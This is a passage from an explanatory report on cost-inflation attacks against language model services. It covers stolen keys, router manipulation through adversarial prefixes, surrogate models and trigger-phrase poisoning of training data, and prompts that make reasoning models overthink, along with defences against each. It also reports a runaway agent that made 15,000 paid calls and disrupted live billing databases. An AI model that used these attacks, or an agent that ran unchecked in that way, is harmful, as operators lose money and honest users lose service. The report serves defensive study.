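The trade seems to be growing, though its size is uncertain. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that researchers at Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Their decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Because these were attacks on decoys, the count is weak evidence of how many real victims there were. As another sign of growth, SecurityBrief US reports Google's finding that the average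 underground price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026.

Small businesses have lost money too. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time — even Google* (2026) summarises reports by The Register about developers who received large bills for Google's Gemini models. Many had put a Google Maps key on a public web page, as Google's instructions told them to. Google later let those keys call Gemini as well, without making the change clear, and strangers used them to do so. Rod Danan, who runs an interview-preparation company, was charged $10,138 in about half an hour. Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, woke up to charges of roughly 17,000 Australian dollars, although he believed he had a $250 spending cap.

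These cases show how fast an account billed per token can lose money, but the published figures are total charges, with no separate amount for reasoning. The thieves and their customers mostly wanted to use the models, so they had no obvious need to make the reasoning longer than their tasks required. But they also had no reason to economise, since a buyer of stolen access can choose the highest effort level for every task at the victim's expense.

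### Free trials and duplicate accounts

People can also get free reasoning by opening one trial account after another. *Freeloaders and token theft are undermining AI economics* (Singh, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company, linked more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to this kind of abuse. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells tools to detect it. The article gives no figure for the money lost, and the share of sign-ups could overstate the cost if many duplicate accounts are rarely used.

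A free-trial account is more valuable to someone abusing it if the trial includes reasoning. At the prices in the earlier example, a trial of 100 messages would use 75 cents' worth of tokens with direct answers, and about $51 worth with 20,000 reasoning tokens per answer. A company that offers reasoning in its free trial may need to worry much more about duplicate accounts than one that offers only direct answers.

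Some of this abuse is organised. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and use proxy servers to pool them, share the cost and help get around the billing limits on premium AI services.

Charging for usage only partly solves the problem. Lovable, a service that builds software from written descriptions, began with subscriptions and now charges by token use once customers exceed their plan's free allowance, according to Singh. That makes heavy customers pay for what they use, but someone who opens a new account each time the free allowance runs out still pays nothing.

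### Runaway agents

Large bills can also result from mistakes. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the best-known example from Mandiant's September report, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) explains what happened. A global financial services company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The company's bill was about $50,000. The agent also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases.

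Nobody attacked the agent, and it isn't clear that any single stretch of reasoning was unusually long. The bill averaged about $3.30 per call, which would buy about 83,000 output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price, so either the calls involved a lot of text or the bill included other services. Churchill calls the failure a "recursive reasoning loop" but doesn't say how much of the $50,000 was for reasoning tokens. The number of calls probably mattered more than the length of each one.

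A much smaller loss involved Branden Jenkins, Maxio's chief executive, who was near the top of the company's leaderboard. Jenkins's prepaid balance for coding with Claude added $1,000 from a credit card whenever it ran out. One weekend, Jenkins checked a usage dashboard and found that the session had cost $1,000. "A thousand is not that much," Jenkins told Lichtenberg, "but for one weekend, it's pretty annoying." Many Maxio employees have to ask for approval when they reach a limit, but Jenkins had no limit.

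Jenkins blamed the choice of model, the agent's mistakes and conversations that drifted from the original task. Some of the $1,000 probably paid for useful work. Because the top-up was automatic, there was no point at which Jenkins had to decide whether to continue. The accounting agent had no such stopping point either, and Churchill argues that a cap on spending or calls would have halted it.

### Is anyone inflating reasoning on purpose?

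No outsider in these incidents deliberately made a model reason for longer to raise someone else's bill. The thieves wanted access they could use or sell, the people with duplicate accounts wanted free answers, and the two agents ran up costs without any attacker. The evidence that attackers can deliberately inflate costs comes from experiments, including Kumar and colleagues' tests with altered web pages and Shafran and colleagues' attacks on routers.

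Such an attack may have happened without being reported. The victim might see only correct answers and a larger invoice, and could easily put the increase down to more customers or harder questions. Even a company that worked out the cause would have little reason to publish it.

There is also an economic reason to expect theft to be more common, because a criminal can sell a stolen key. Making a competitor's chatbot reason for longer produces no direct income, and the attacker has to hope that the competitor raises its prices or closes. Arbitrage brings a direct benefit, but most individual users would probably save too little to justify much effort. It could be more attractive to someone who sends thousands of queries a day or resells the answers.

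### Will falling prices solve the problem?

The problem might shrink as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall that is much faster than the average. Epoch's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

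A fall of this size would help some operators a lot. In the arbitrage example, the strong model cost 50 cents per query and the application charged 5. After one year at Epoch's average rate, the same quality of answer would cost less than 4 cents, so the operator would profit even on users who always got the strong model. This works only if the operator keeps charging 5 cents and its customers remain satisfied with last year's quality. Competitors would have the same savings and could cut their prices or offer a newer model at the same price.

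If all token prices fell by the same proportion, the answer in the earlier price example would still cost 68 times as much with reasoning as without it. An operator that based its prices or budget on the cost of ordinary answers would be just as exposed as before. Attackers who pay for their own requests would also pay less.

Epoch's figure measures the cost of a set level of performance, not the average price of AI, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. To get the full saving, an operator has to keep switching to the cheapest model that meets the old standard. Many operators want the best model available instead, as do thieves. Underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in the year Epoch published its estimate, which suggests that access to the leading models was becoming more valuable to criminals. The number of tokens per task can also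 rise, because agents take more steps and newer models may reason for longer.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. If a model priced at $10 per million output tokens uses 20,000 tokens on a task, it costs 20 cents, while a model priced at $25 that uses 5,000 costs 12.5 cents. Chen and colleagues studied such reversals in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026). Moon's *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. On single questions, Chen and colleagues attributed the reversals to the number of reasoning tokens. For agents, extra turns and longer context also contributed. An article summarised on daily.dev, apparently about an earlier version of the study, mentions a model that cost 28 times as much as another on one benchmark, even though the other's list price was 1.7 times as high.

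Costs also vary widely when the model and its settings stay the same. Moon gave Claude Fable 5 the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, once each. It solved all of them. The median answer cost 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $1.99.

In a separate test, Moon compared calls to Claude Sonnet 5 that explicitly asked for high effort with calls that left the effort level out. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default, so the two should have cost about the same. The explicit requests cost an average of 8 cents per call, compared with 7 cents for the default, and Moon found no clear difference in accuracy. The order of the calls might explain part of the gap, since the explicit request always came first in the queue.

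Even without an attack, an operator could easily underestimate what Fable 5 costs to run. In Moon's figures, the average cost per problem was about 22 cents and the median was 10 cents, so an operator that budgeted for the median would have spent about twice as much as planned.

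## Steering a router towards the expensive model

An operator that budgets for a mix of cheap and expensive answers relies on its router to maintain that mix. In experiments since early 2025, adding a short piece of text has often sent easy questions to the expensive model, although this has worked much less well on some commercial routers than on the open-source ones.

### Threshold routers

Most of the routers in these experiments work in the same way. A threshold router reads a query $x$, gives it a score $S(x)$ and compares the score with a fixed number $\tau$:

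$$\text{model}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{strong} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{weak} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score estimates how much the query needs the strong model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes several ways to calculate it. Simple routers use features such as length, rare words and complicated syntax. Others use a classifier trained on past results, or have a language model judge the query's difficulty.

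To choose $\tau$, the operator runs the router on sample queries and finds the value that sends the desired share, say 20%, to the strong model. That share holds only if real traffic resembles the sample, so an operator can overspend through poor calibration alone. When Shafran and colleagues set thresholds using general chat questions and then tried them on school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model.

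Shafran and colleagues call the part of a system that decides which models to use its control plane, a term from computer networking. Control plane integrity means that nobody can subvert those decisions by sending specially designed queries. Their formal definition starts from the operator's policy, for instance that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $q$ queries should go to the strong model:

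$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} s_j \le \varepsilon$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if query $j$ goes to the strong model and 0 otherwise. An attacker succeeds by choosing queries that push the fraction above $\varepsilon$. A saboteur can send anything, including a stream of hard problems, but a user seeking arbitrage has to alter their own questions without making the answers worse. The experiments mostly test the user's task, which is harder.

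### What a small attacker adds to the bill

Suppose a service handles 100,000 queries a day. The strong model costs $0.03 per query and the weak one $0.002. If 20% of queries go to the strong model, the service pays $600 a day for the strong model and $160 for the weak one, or $760 in total.

Suppose one attacker sends 5% of the traffic, with the same mix of easy and hard questions as everyone else. Of those 5,000 queries, 4,000 would normally go to the weak model. If the attacker gets them all sent to the strong model instead, each costs an extra $0.028, which adds $112 a day, or about 15%. The share of queries going to the strong model rises only from 20% to 24%. A week of slightly harder questions could cause the same rise, and if the operator's policy allows 25%, the attack stays within the limit.

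In general, for $N$ queries, an attacker's share $a$, a normal strong share $\varphi$, and costs $c_s$ and $c_w$ for the strong and weak models, the added cost is

$$N a (1-\varphi)(c_s - c_w)$$

Operators whose routers save them the most money are the most exposed. If only 5% of queries normally went to the strong model, the bill would be $340, and the same attacker would increase it by $133, or 39%.

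The strong share can also hide part of the cost, because some queries to the strong model cost more than others. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which a router sends 2% of queries to a model that is 25 times as expensive per token. Compared with using that model for everything, routing should cut costs about 17-fold. But if those 2% are long queries that use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the real saving is less than 1.5-fold. An attacker could exploit this by making the forced queries long. If each of the 5,000 forced queries were long enough to cost $0.09, the attack would add $412 a day, or 54%, and the strong share would still be 24%.

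The operator could raise the threshold until the strong model again received 20% of queries. At the original prices that would return the bill to $760, but 5,000 of the 20,000 queries sent to the strong model would now come from the attacker. Honest users would get 15,000 instead of 19,000, so about a fifth of their questions that used to reach the strong model would get a weaker answer.

### One prefix for every question

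In January 2025, Shafran and colleagues looked for short strings that, when placed before any query, would make a router send it to the strong model. They tested four open-source routers, all trained on people's judgements of which of two models had answered better. Each router's threshold sent roughly half of the queries to each model. They made ten strings per router and tried them on 72 open-ended questions, 100 exam questions and 100 school mathematics problems.

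The first setting was white-box, meaning the attacker knows exactly how the router works and can calculate its scores. The table gives the percentage of queries that moved to the strong model, out of those that would otherwise have gone to the weak one.

| Router | How it scores a query | Open-ended | Exam | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Compares it with past queries and how the models did on them | 100% | 90% | 98% |
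| Matrix factorisation | Matches a numerical profile of the query with one of each model | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | Uses a small language model to predict which answer people would prefer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM classifier | Uses a larger language model to rate difficulty from 1 to 5 | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No query moved from the expensive model to the cheaper one. Making a string took an average of 6 to 31 minutes on one GPU, depending on the router, and the attacker could then reuse it on any question.

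In the transfer setting, the attacker doesn't know how the target router works and uses a string made for a different one, without sending the target any test queries. The success rate still averaged about 70% but varied widely. Strings made for the BERT classifier moved only 16% of exam questions to the expensive model when used on the matrix factorisation router.

The added text did little harm to the answers. In the white-box tests on mathematics, where the strong model was clearly better, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. On the other two sets the models had similar abilities, so the scores hardly changed. Some responses included a remark that part of the question looked like a jumble of characters, but still answered it. To save money, Shafran and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the strong one. In a smaller test with a version of GPT-4 in that role, accuracy on mathematics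 rose to 85–90%, so a user could use the attack to get nearly the full benefit of the strong model at a discount.

The researchers then tried all 40 strings on commercial routing services that they knew much less about. On Unify, the strings moved between 79% and 91% of queries from the weak model to the strong one, on average, and raised the total cost about 1.7-fold. On OpenRouter, nine of the strings sent every query to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, but many others had no effect. The strings worked least well on NotDiamond, where they moved only 15% to 21% of the weak model's queries to the strong one. NotDiamond already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the strong model, which left less for an attacker to gain. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the strings also did badly with another pair of models, where the normal share was 54%.

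### Why the same text works on different questions

A router has to be much cheaper to run than the models it chooses between, or it would use up the savings. It therefore uses a fairly simple calculation that turns all the text into one number, without separating the question from the text around it. Adding text with enough of the features that the router scores as difficult can push an easy question past the threshold for the expensive model, whatever the question is about.

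Shafran and colleagues found that adding a question to one of their strings often lowered the score compared with the string alone, so the strings' effect doesn't come from longer text always scoring higher. The combination usually still scored well above the question alone because the string's own score was so high.

To find the cause, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, compared the LLM classifier's internal representations of about 1,100 easy queries and a similar number of hard ones, with and without added text. The altered queries formed a tight cluster closer to ordinary hard queries than to ordinary easy ones. The models that answer the questions can ignore the added text, but the router has learned to treat it as a sign of difficulty.

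A small increase in a router's score can be enough to redirect a query. On school mathematics, added text raised the similarity router's score by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, yet moved about 90% of the easier problems to the strong model. This router gives most queries nearly the same score, so a tiny change can move a query across the threshold. The thresholds that split four different sets of queries in half all fell between 22.1% and 22.9%. On the matrix factorisation router, the average increase was 87 points.

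### Asking for the strong model

Shafran and colleagues also tried a simpler method than searching for a string, which was to add an instruction to treat the question as complex. They tested four wordings, and most failed. On the matrix factorisation router, no query moved up to the strong model, and between 31% and 100% of the queries that had been going there moved down. These routers score an instruction as more text instead of following it, and a clear English sentence may look like part of an easy query.

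The one exception was a wording written by Google's Gemini. With the BERT classifier, it moved at least 98% of the weak model's queries to the expensive model, while the other three wordings moved between none and 75%. The result seems to depend on which words the classifier associates with difficulty, so an operator can't assume that plain requests are harmless.

Some products allow such a request, as ChatGPT did with the GPT-5 router. An operator that offers the same feature at a fixed price has in effect told its customers how to choose the expensive model.

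People may also push a router towards the strong, expensive models without meaning to. In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) added a common request to reason step by step to queries sent through OpenRouter, and the share routed to strong models rose from 27% to 42%. On five open-source routers, the effect of the same request ranged from a small fall to a rise of 12 percentage points. Many people include phrases like this out of habit, and the operator pays for any extra use of the strong models.

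### How much the attacker needs to see

In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues retested the same four routers on three benchmarks, with attackers who had different levels of access. In their gray-box setting, the attacker can see the router's scores but not its internal workings. They used Shafran and colleagues' method for this setting, so the results partly repeat the earlier tests, which were called white-box.

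With this access, close to 90% of attacks on the BERT classifier and the similarity router succeeded on each of the three benchmarks. Against the matrix factorisation router, fewer than 70% of attacks succeeded on exam questions, but 99% succeeded in mathematics.

An attacker who can't see the router's scores or internals can still have a language model write a prefix based on the typical features of hard queries. On mathematics, this worked 90% of the time against the BERT classifier, 79% against the similarity router, 63% against matrix factorisation and 41% against the LLM classifier. Hiding the scores therefore helps more with some routers than with others. More access doesn't always make an attack more successful. On mathematics, attackers with full knowledge of the LLM classifier's internals succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 86% for those who saw only its scores. Zhang and colleagues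 suggest this was because the full-access attack was developed on chat questions.

For cost attacks, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them. Someone with that access could do much more harm than raising costs, so a user who alters their own queries is a more plausible attacker. The measurements apply equally to that case. The reverse problem, sending hard questions to the weak model, was generally less severe in the same tests.

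The tests used old models, with GPT-4o as the strong one and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Newer models would change the figures for cost and answer quality, but not the share of queries that moved, because the router decides before either model runs. The age of the routers matters more, since all four come from one open-source project from 2024 and commercial routers may behave differently. Moslem and Kelleher note that production systems typically combine several routing strategies, and some also learn from users' feedback, so rewording one query might affect them less.

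### Copying a router from the outside

Commercial services rarely show customers a router's score, but they usually show which model answered, because the price depends on it. In April 2026 Tang and colleagues showed that this can be enough to attack a router. They sent a router 120 queries and used its choices to train a surrogate, an imitation they could study freely. The surrogate combined several open-source routers with a small trainable part, so that it could imitate targets of different designs. They then designed a piece of text that steered the surrogate towards the expensive model, and added it to queries sent to the real router.

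The table gives the share of all queries that went to the strong models, averaged over six sets of questions.

| Target router | Normal queries | Altered queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 40% | 89% |
| Matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% |
| OpenRouter (commercial) | 27% | 74% |

On OpenRouter, the average price per million tokens rose 2.7-fold on one set of questions and 2.9-fold on another. The 120 test queries had cost $0.98, about what 35 redirected queries would cost the operator in the earlier example.

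P2L's routing barely changed, and the step-by-step request worked just as well on it. On OpenRouter, the share of short factual questions sent to the strong model rose from zero to 31%, while the share of difficult open-ended questions rose only from 57% to 61%.

An operator could make its router harder to copy by hiding which model answered, but customers who pay different prices for different models couldn't then check their bills. An operator that charges a flat price can hide the choice more easily, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's automatic mode in ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues couldn't train a surrogate for that mode, so they tested text designed for OpenRouter on it, using 50 questions.

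The evidence that this worked is indirect. Another model compared the responses and picked the one to the altered question in 32 of 50 cases (64%). That isn't strong evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The responses to the altered questions also resembled the style of GPT-5's reasoning mode more closely. In one case, ChatGPT gave a quick, wrong answer to the original question but reasoned for 51 seconds about the altered one and got it right. OpenAI has removed automatic switching for many users since GPT-5's launch, so the test is of little use for judging ChatGPT today.

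### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also tamper with a router's training data before deployment. Many routers learn from votes on public websites, where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Lin, Ji and colleagues simulated an attacker who submits false votes in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (2025). They added a fixed phrase to 10% of the easy queries in a training set and changed the records so that the strong model appeared to have won.

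The LLM classifier router then sent 98% of queries containing the phrase to the strong model, and the matrix factorisation router sent 86%. On queries without the phrase, their accuracy fell by only 4.8% and 0.2% respectively, so an operator who tested only ordinary queries would probably not notice the change.

The attack needs many false votes. Zhang and colleagues count 38,547 questions in the dataset that Lin and colleagues compiled. If half of them were easy, the attacker would have to falsify nearly 2,000 votes. Lin and colleagues edited the data directly, so they didn't test whether a real website would accept that many suspicious votes. Routers that learn from their own users might be an easier target, because a product with few customers collects much less data.

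Poisoning had almost no effect on the similarity router, which has no trained parameters. At most 1.3% of queries with the phrase went to the strong model. The advantage of a training-free router is much less clear against altered queries. Lin and colleagues conclude that such routers are the most robust type in general, and their own attack on deployed routers fits this, since it moved only 30% of easy queries on the similarity router. But Zhang and colleagues' version of the same method moved 79% of mathematics problems on it, and Shafran and colleagues' strings were even more effective. The studies used different questions and thresholds, so it's hard to say which type of router is safest against altered queries.

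### Filtering out altered queries

Many of the strings look like nonsense, so an operator might try to filter them by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, this filter caught 97% of altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. However, attackers can produce strings that look ordinary and still steer the router to the expensive model.

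Other simple defences did worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Taking a majority vote among four routers stopped almost no attacks, because text that steered one router to the expensive model usually steered the others too. Of two existing safety filters, one did little better than guessing, and the other flagged nearly all normal queries as well as the altered ones.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, RerouteGuard, checks each query before it reaches the router. They trained a small language model on pairs of queries to tell whether the two were of the same kind (both normal or both altered) or mixed. For each new query, the detector compares it with four queries known to be normal and takes a majority vote. This takes about nine milliseconds.

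The detector was more than 99% accurate across three types of attack and four sets of queries. Zhang and colleagues report an average false positive rate (the share of normal queries wrongly flagged) below 2.5% in their introduction, but give a looser bound of 4% in their conclusion. On a separate set of 11,421 hard questions, the detector was 96% accurate, so it wrongly flagged about 4% of the questions that most need the strong model.

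The test strings were new to the detector, but they came from the same three attack methods as the training strings, and all of them went before the question. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attacks that add text at the end, as Tang and colleagues' later attack does. When they adapted the attacks to the detector, it still stopped every attack that used only scores but missed about 30% of those with full access.

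Even a low false positive rate matters if attacks are rare. In the earlier example, with 5,000 altered queries among 100,000, a detector with a 2.5% false positive rate would flag about 2,400 honest queries along with nearly all the altered ones, so roughly a third of the flags would be wrong. If only 100 queries were altered, 96% of the flags would be wrong.

RerouteGuard blocks the queries it flags, so all those honest users would get no answer. Shafran and colleagues mention a gentler option: sending flagged queries to the weak model. Easy questions flagged by mistake would have gone there anyway, so only hard questions would get weaker answers. At the 4% error rate, that would affect about 760 of the 19,000 queries from honest users that normally reach the strong model each day, compared with 4,000 if the operator raised the threshold for everyone.

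## Prompts written to make a model reason for too long

A router decides which model answers, but how long that model reasons depends largely on the question the user writes. A user who pays by the token would only raise their own bill by making the model reason for too long, so the risk is mainly to providers and operators that charge a fixed price or nothing.

In the ReasoningBomb study, Liu and colleagues found that ten models used an average of 1,158 output tokens on short factual questions and 18,759 on prompts written to prolong their reasoning. Suppose, as in the earlier subscription example, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and the provider spends $5 on computing per million tokens. The fee would then cover about 3,450 answers to the factual questions, or about 213 to the prompts that prolong reasoning.

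### Why models keep reasoning

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it generates a special token that marks the end. Without a cap, its reasoning has no set length, and problems that look hard make it reason for longer. The same ten models averaged 4,267 tokens on SimpleBench, a set of short puzzles, and 11,926 on problems from the 2024 AIME.

Reasoning length seems to be partly set before the reasoning starts. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from an open model's internal state just after the model read the prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.75 on the training data, but only 0.56 on new prompts and on a different model. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for just under a third of the variation in length, so a lot still depends on how the reasoning unfolds.

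Missing information also prolongs reasoning. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that leave out a fact needed for the answer. Reasoning models used two to four times as many tokens on these as on well-defined questions. They often identified the missing fact early, but instead of pointing it out and stopping, they reread the question and generated guesses about what the user meant. Models without a reasoning mode gave shorter answers and identified the problem quickly.

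The effect varies with the model and the problem. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a similar comparison. On competition mathematics, missing information raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average output from 2,889 tokens to 8,043. On two sets of easy school problems, its output fell slightly, perhaps because it was more obvious that information was missing.

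It is less clear why models don't give up. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer and so can encourage repeated checking. A model trained mostly on solvable problems probably also gets little practice at recognising unsolvable ones. This is plausible but hard to confirm, and Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of resource consumption threats, describe the research on mechanisms as offering only partial clues.

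### Overthinking and unbounded drift

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues divide excessive generation into two types. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and can still stop normally, but it does far more work than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the task and the usual stopping behaviour no longer control the output, and the model may repeat itself in a loop. When a response starts as overthinking and turns into drift, they classify it by the mechanism that does most to prolong it.

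Overthinking ends by itself, so its cost depends on the problem and the model, but drift may continue until it reaches a cap, which then determines the cost.

Researchers often can't tell overthinking from drift, because their experiments cut the model off before it's clear whether it would have stopped on its own. The survey lists the attack from *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) under overthinking. But Li and colleagues cut off most responses at 4,096 tokens, and they describe repetitive patterns at low randomness settings and chaotic text at high ones, which sounds more like drift. In the ReasoningBomb tests, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 32,530 tokens under a limit of 32,768. Nearly every response must have come close to the limit or reached it, and nobody knows how many would have ended without it.

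### What an attacker needs

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that requires the most access. The attacker uses a copy of the model's weights to find ten tokens that prolong the reasoning when added to a question. In tests on two small open models, average reasoning on school mathematics rose from 574 tokens to 1,914 on one model and from 169 to 1,531 on the other, a ninefold increase for the second. The answers got shorter, so total output rose only 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold.

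Accuracy rose too, from 70% to 92% and from 82% to 88%, although each figure rests on only 50 questions.

However, attackers who run a model on their own hardware raise only their own costs, so the attack matters only if the added text also works on models that other people pay for. There the effect was modest. The largest increase on OpenAI's o3-mini was from about 390 tokens to 982, which adds 1.5 cents at $25 per million tokens. On DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, text designed for one of the small models slightly shortened the output.

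ThinkTrap needs much less access. The attacker only has to send prompts and see how long the responses are. Li and colleagues ran an automated search against eight models and found 20-token prompts that reached the 4,096-token limit. For four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the search used about 10,000 tokens in total, which cost roughly 10 cents for Gemini and 2 cents for DeepSeek. That total leaves room for very few long responses, which suggests that such prompts aren't rare.

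Li and colleagues also sent these prompts to servers they had permission to overload. In one test, a small model on four consumer graphics cards received ten prompts a minute, each of which took around four minutes to process. After about 80 prompts, the cards ran short of memory and many requests failed. Throughput in their private tests fell to as little as 1% of normal. This slowdown was far worse than the small delays Feng and colleagues measured on an eight-GPU server, but that server had spare memory. The result probably applies more to small self-hosted services than to large providers.

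Attackers using ThinkTrap often have to search for new prompts for each target model. When unrelated models were given prompts designed for a small DeepSeek model, most of their responses stayed below 800 tokens. The prompts worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 examples, even those with a different architecture, so the weakness may come from the training examples.

Wang and colleagues also need only text access, and they use about 60 queries per model. Their search breaks up the logic of ordinary mathematics problems until the statements and the question no longer fit together. The largest increase they report, 26-fold, is in the length of DeepSeek-R1's longest responses on one set of problems. On average, DeepSeek-R1's output on that set rose from 355 to 8,817 tokens, while the other three models' output rose about fourfold. DeepSeek-R1's ratio is so high mainly because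 its original output was so short. Qwen3-Thinking's output reached a higher average, 13,007 tokens, but that was only a 3.6-fold increase.

These problems transfer to other models better than ThinkTrap's prompts do. Wang and colleagues developed some of them on a small open model, then sent them unchanged to the four larger models. On easy arithmetic problems, average output rose 2.3-fold to 8.1-fold.

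| Study | Access | Models attacked | Average output under attack | Is the answer still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Model weights | Two small open models | 1,600 to 2,100 tokens | Usually |
| Li and colleagues | Prompts and response lengths | Eight, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to the 4,096-token limit | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts and responses | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,600 to 13,000 tokens on competition problems | The altered problems may have no correct answer |
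| Liu and colleagues | Prompts only, after training on a separate open model | Ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 18,759 tokens | Not measured |

Only the attack by Si and colleagues has been shown to give the user a useful answer. The other attacks suit someone who wants to harm the provider or operator and doesn't care about the response.

### ReasoningBomb

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues described an attack that produces new prompts on demand. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write short puzzles, and rewarded it for puzzles that their length predictor rated as likely to cause long reasoning. They made three versions, with puzzles limited to 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and generated 150 puzzles with each.

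ReasoningBomb was tested on five open reasoning models, three commercial ones, and two open models without a reasoning mode. The 256-token version induced the most reasoning, an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens across the eight reasoning models. The 128-token version had the highest amplification ratio, 286.7, with about 60 input tokens per prompt and 17,096 output tokens. The abstract gives both the 19,263 average and the 286.7 ratio for ReasoningBomb, but no single version achieved both. The 256-token version had a ratio of 104, only slightly above the 97 for ordinary AIME problems.

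Results on the commercial models varied widely. The table shows average output tokens. The fourth column covers the 256-token version, and the last column gives the best result from the earlier attacks that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Model | Factual questions | AIME 2024 | ReasoningBomb | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 32,285 |
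| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 11,301 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 18,684 |

To avoid burdening these services, Liu and colleagues sent each of them only a tenth of the prompts, so the ReasoningBomb figures rest on 15 puzzles per model and the AIME figures on three problems, with three runs of each. GPT-5 ran at medium effort, while Claude and Gemini could use up to 32,000 reasoning tokens, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 is inherently harder to attack.

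ReasoningBomb did best on average across the ten models, but its lead over simpler methods is not large. Without special training, the same small model wrote puzzles that induced 13,904 tokens with its own reasoning off and 12,201 with it on. Training raised the higher figure by 35%. The AIME problems, which anyone can download, induced 64% as many tokens as ReasoningBomb. Most of the effect therefore comes from giving a reasoning model a hard problem, which takes an attacker very little skill.

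### Are the three conditions necessary?

Liu and colleagues argue that any practical attack must meet three conditions, and they offer a proof for each. A short prompt must trigger a long output (amplification). Prompts and responses must resemble normal use (stealthiness). The attacker must be able to keep improving the prompts without the search slowing down as it succeeds (optimisability). The proofs rest on assumptions about what limits the attacker and how the provider defends itself, and some attacks in their tests did well without meeting all three conditions.

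The argument for amplification starts with a prompt that always pushes the output to a cap, $L_{\text{cap}}$. The ratio is then

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{cap}}}{L_{\text{in}}}$$

so a shorter prompt always gives a higher ratio. But a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher cost. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, cutting the prompt from 180 tokens to 60 triples the ratio, from 182 to 546. By the simple cost formula given earlier, it also reduces the provider's cost by about 0.4%, because there is less input to process.

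Liu and colleagues assume a subscriber whose plan limits the number of messages, so the total output per message matters more than the ratio. Their data supports this, as the 256-token version had a much lower ratio than the 128-token one but induced more tokens. The highest figure for Claude came from AutoDoS, an earlier attack whose prompts average over 5,000 tokens and whose ratio across all the models is only 2.2.

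Stealth matters if the provider inspects requests. Most ReasoningBomb prompts passed the filters that Liu and colleagues tried. Without filtering, a strange-looking prompt works just as well. ThinkTrap overwhelmed unfiltered test servers with prompts that Wang and colleagues describe as hard to read. An attacker with many free accounts might also accept losing some of them.

The argument for optimisability is that an attacker who measures success by running the victim model has to wait longer as the prompts improve. In one test with seven increasingly effective prompts, the time per query grew from 23 seconds to 191, while the length predictor took about 0.2 milliseconds each time. The predictor would therefore save a lot of time for an attacker testing many thousands of prompts. But Li and colleagues measured real responses and still finished within an hour, at a cost of less than 50 cents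 per model, and the untrained puzzle writer used no search.

So none of the conditions is strictly necessary. Together they describe an efficient attack on a flat-price service that filters its traffic, which is a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues make.

### What 10% of the traffic can do

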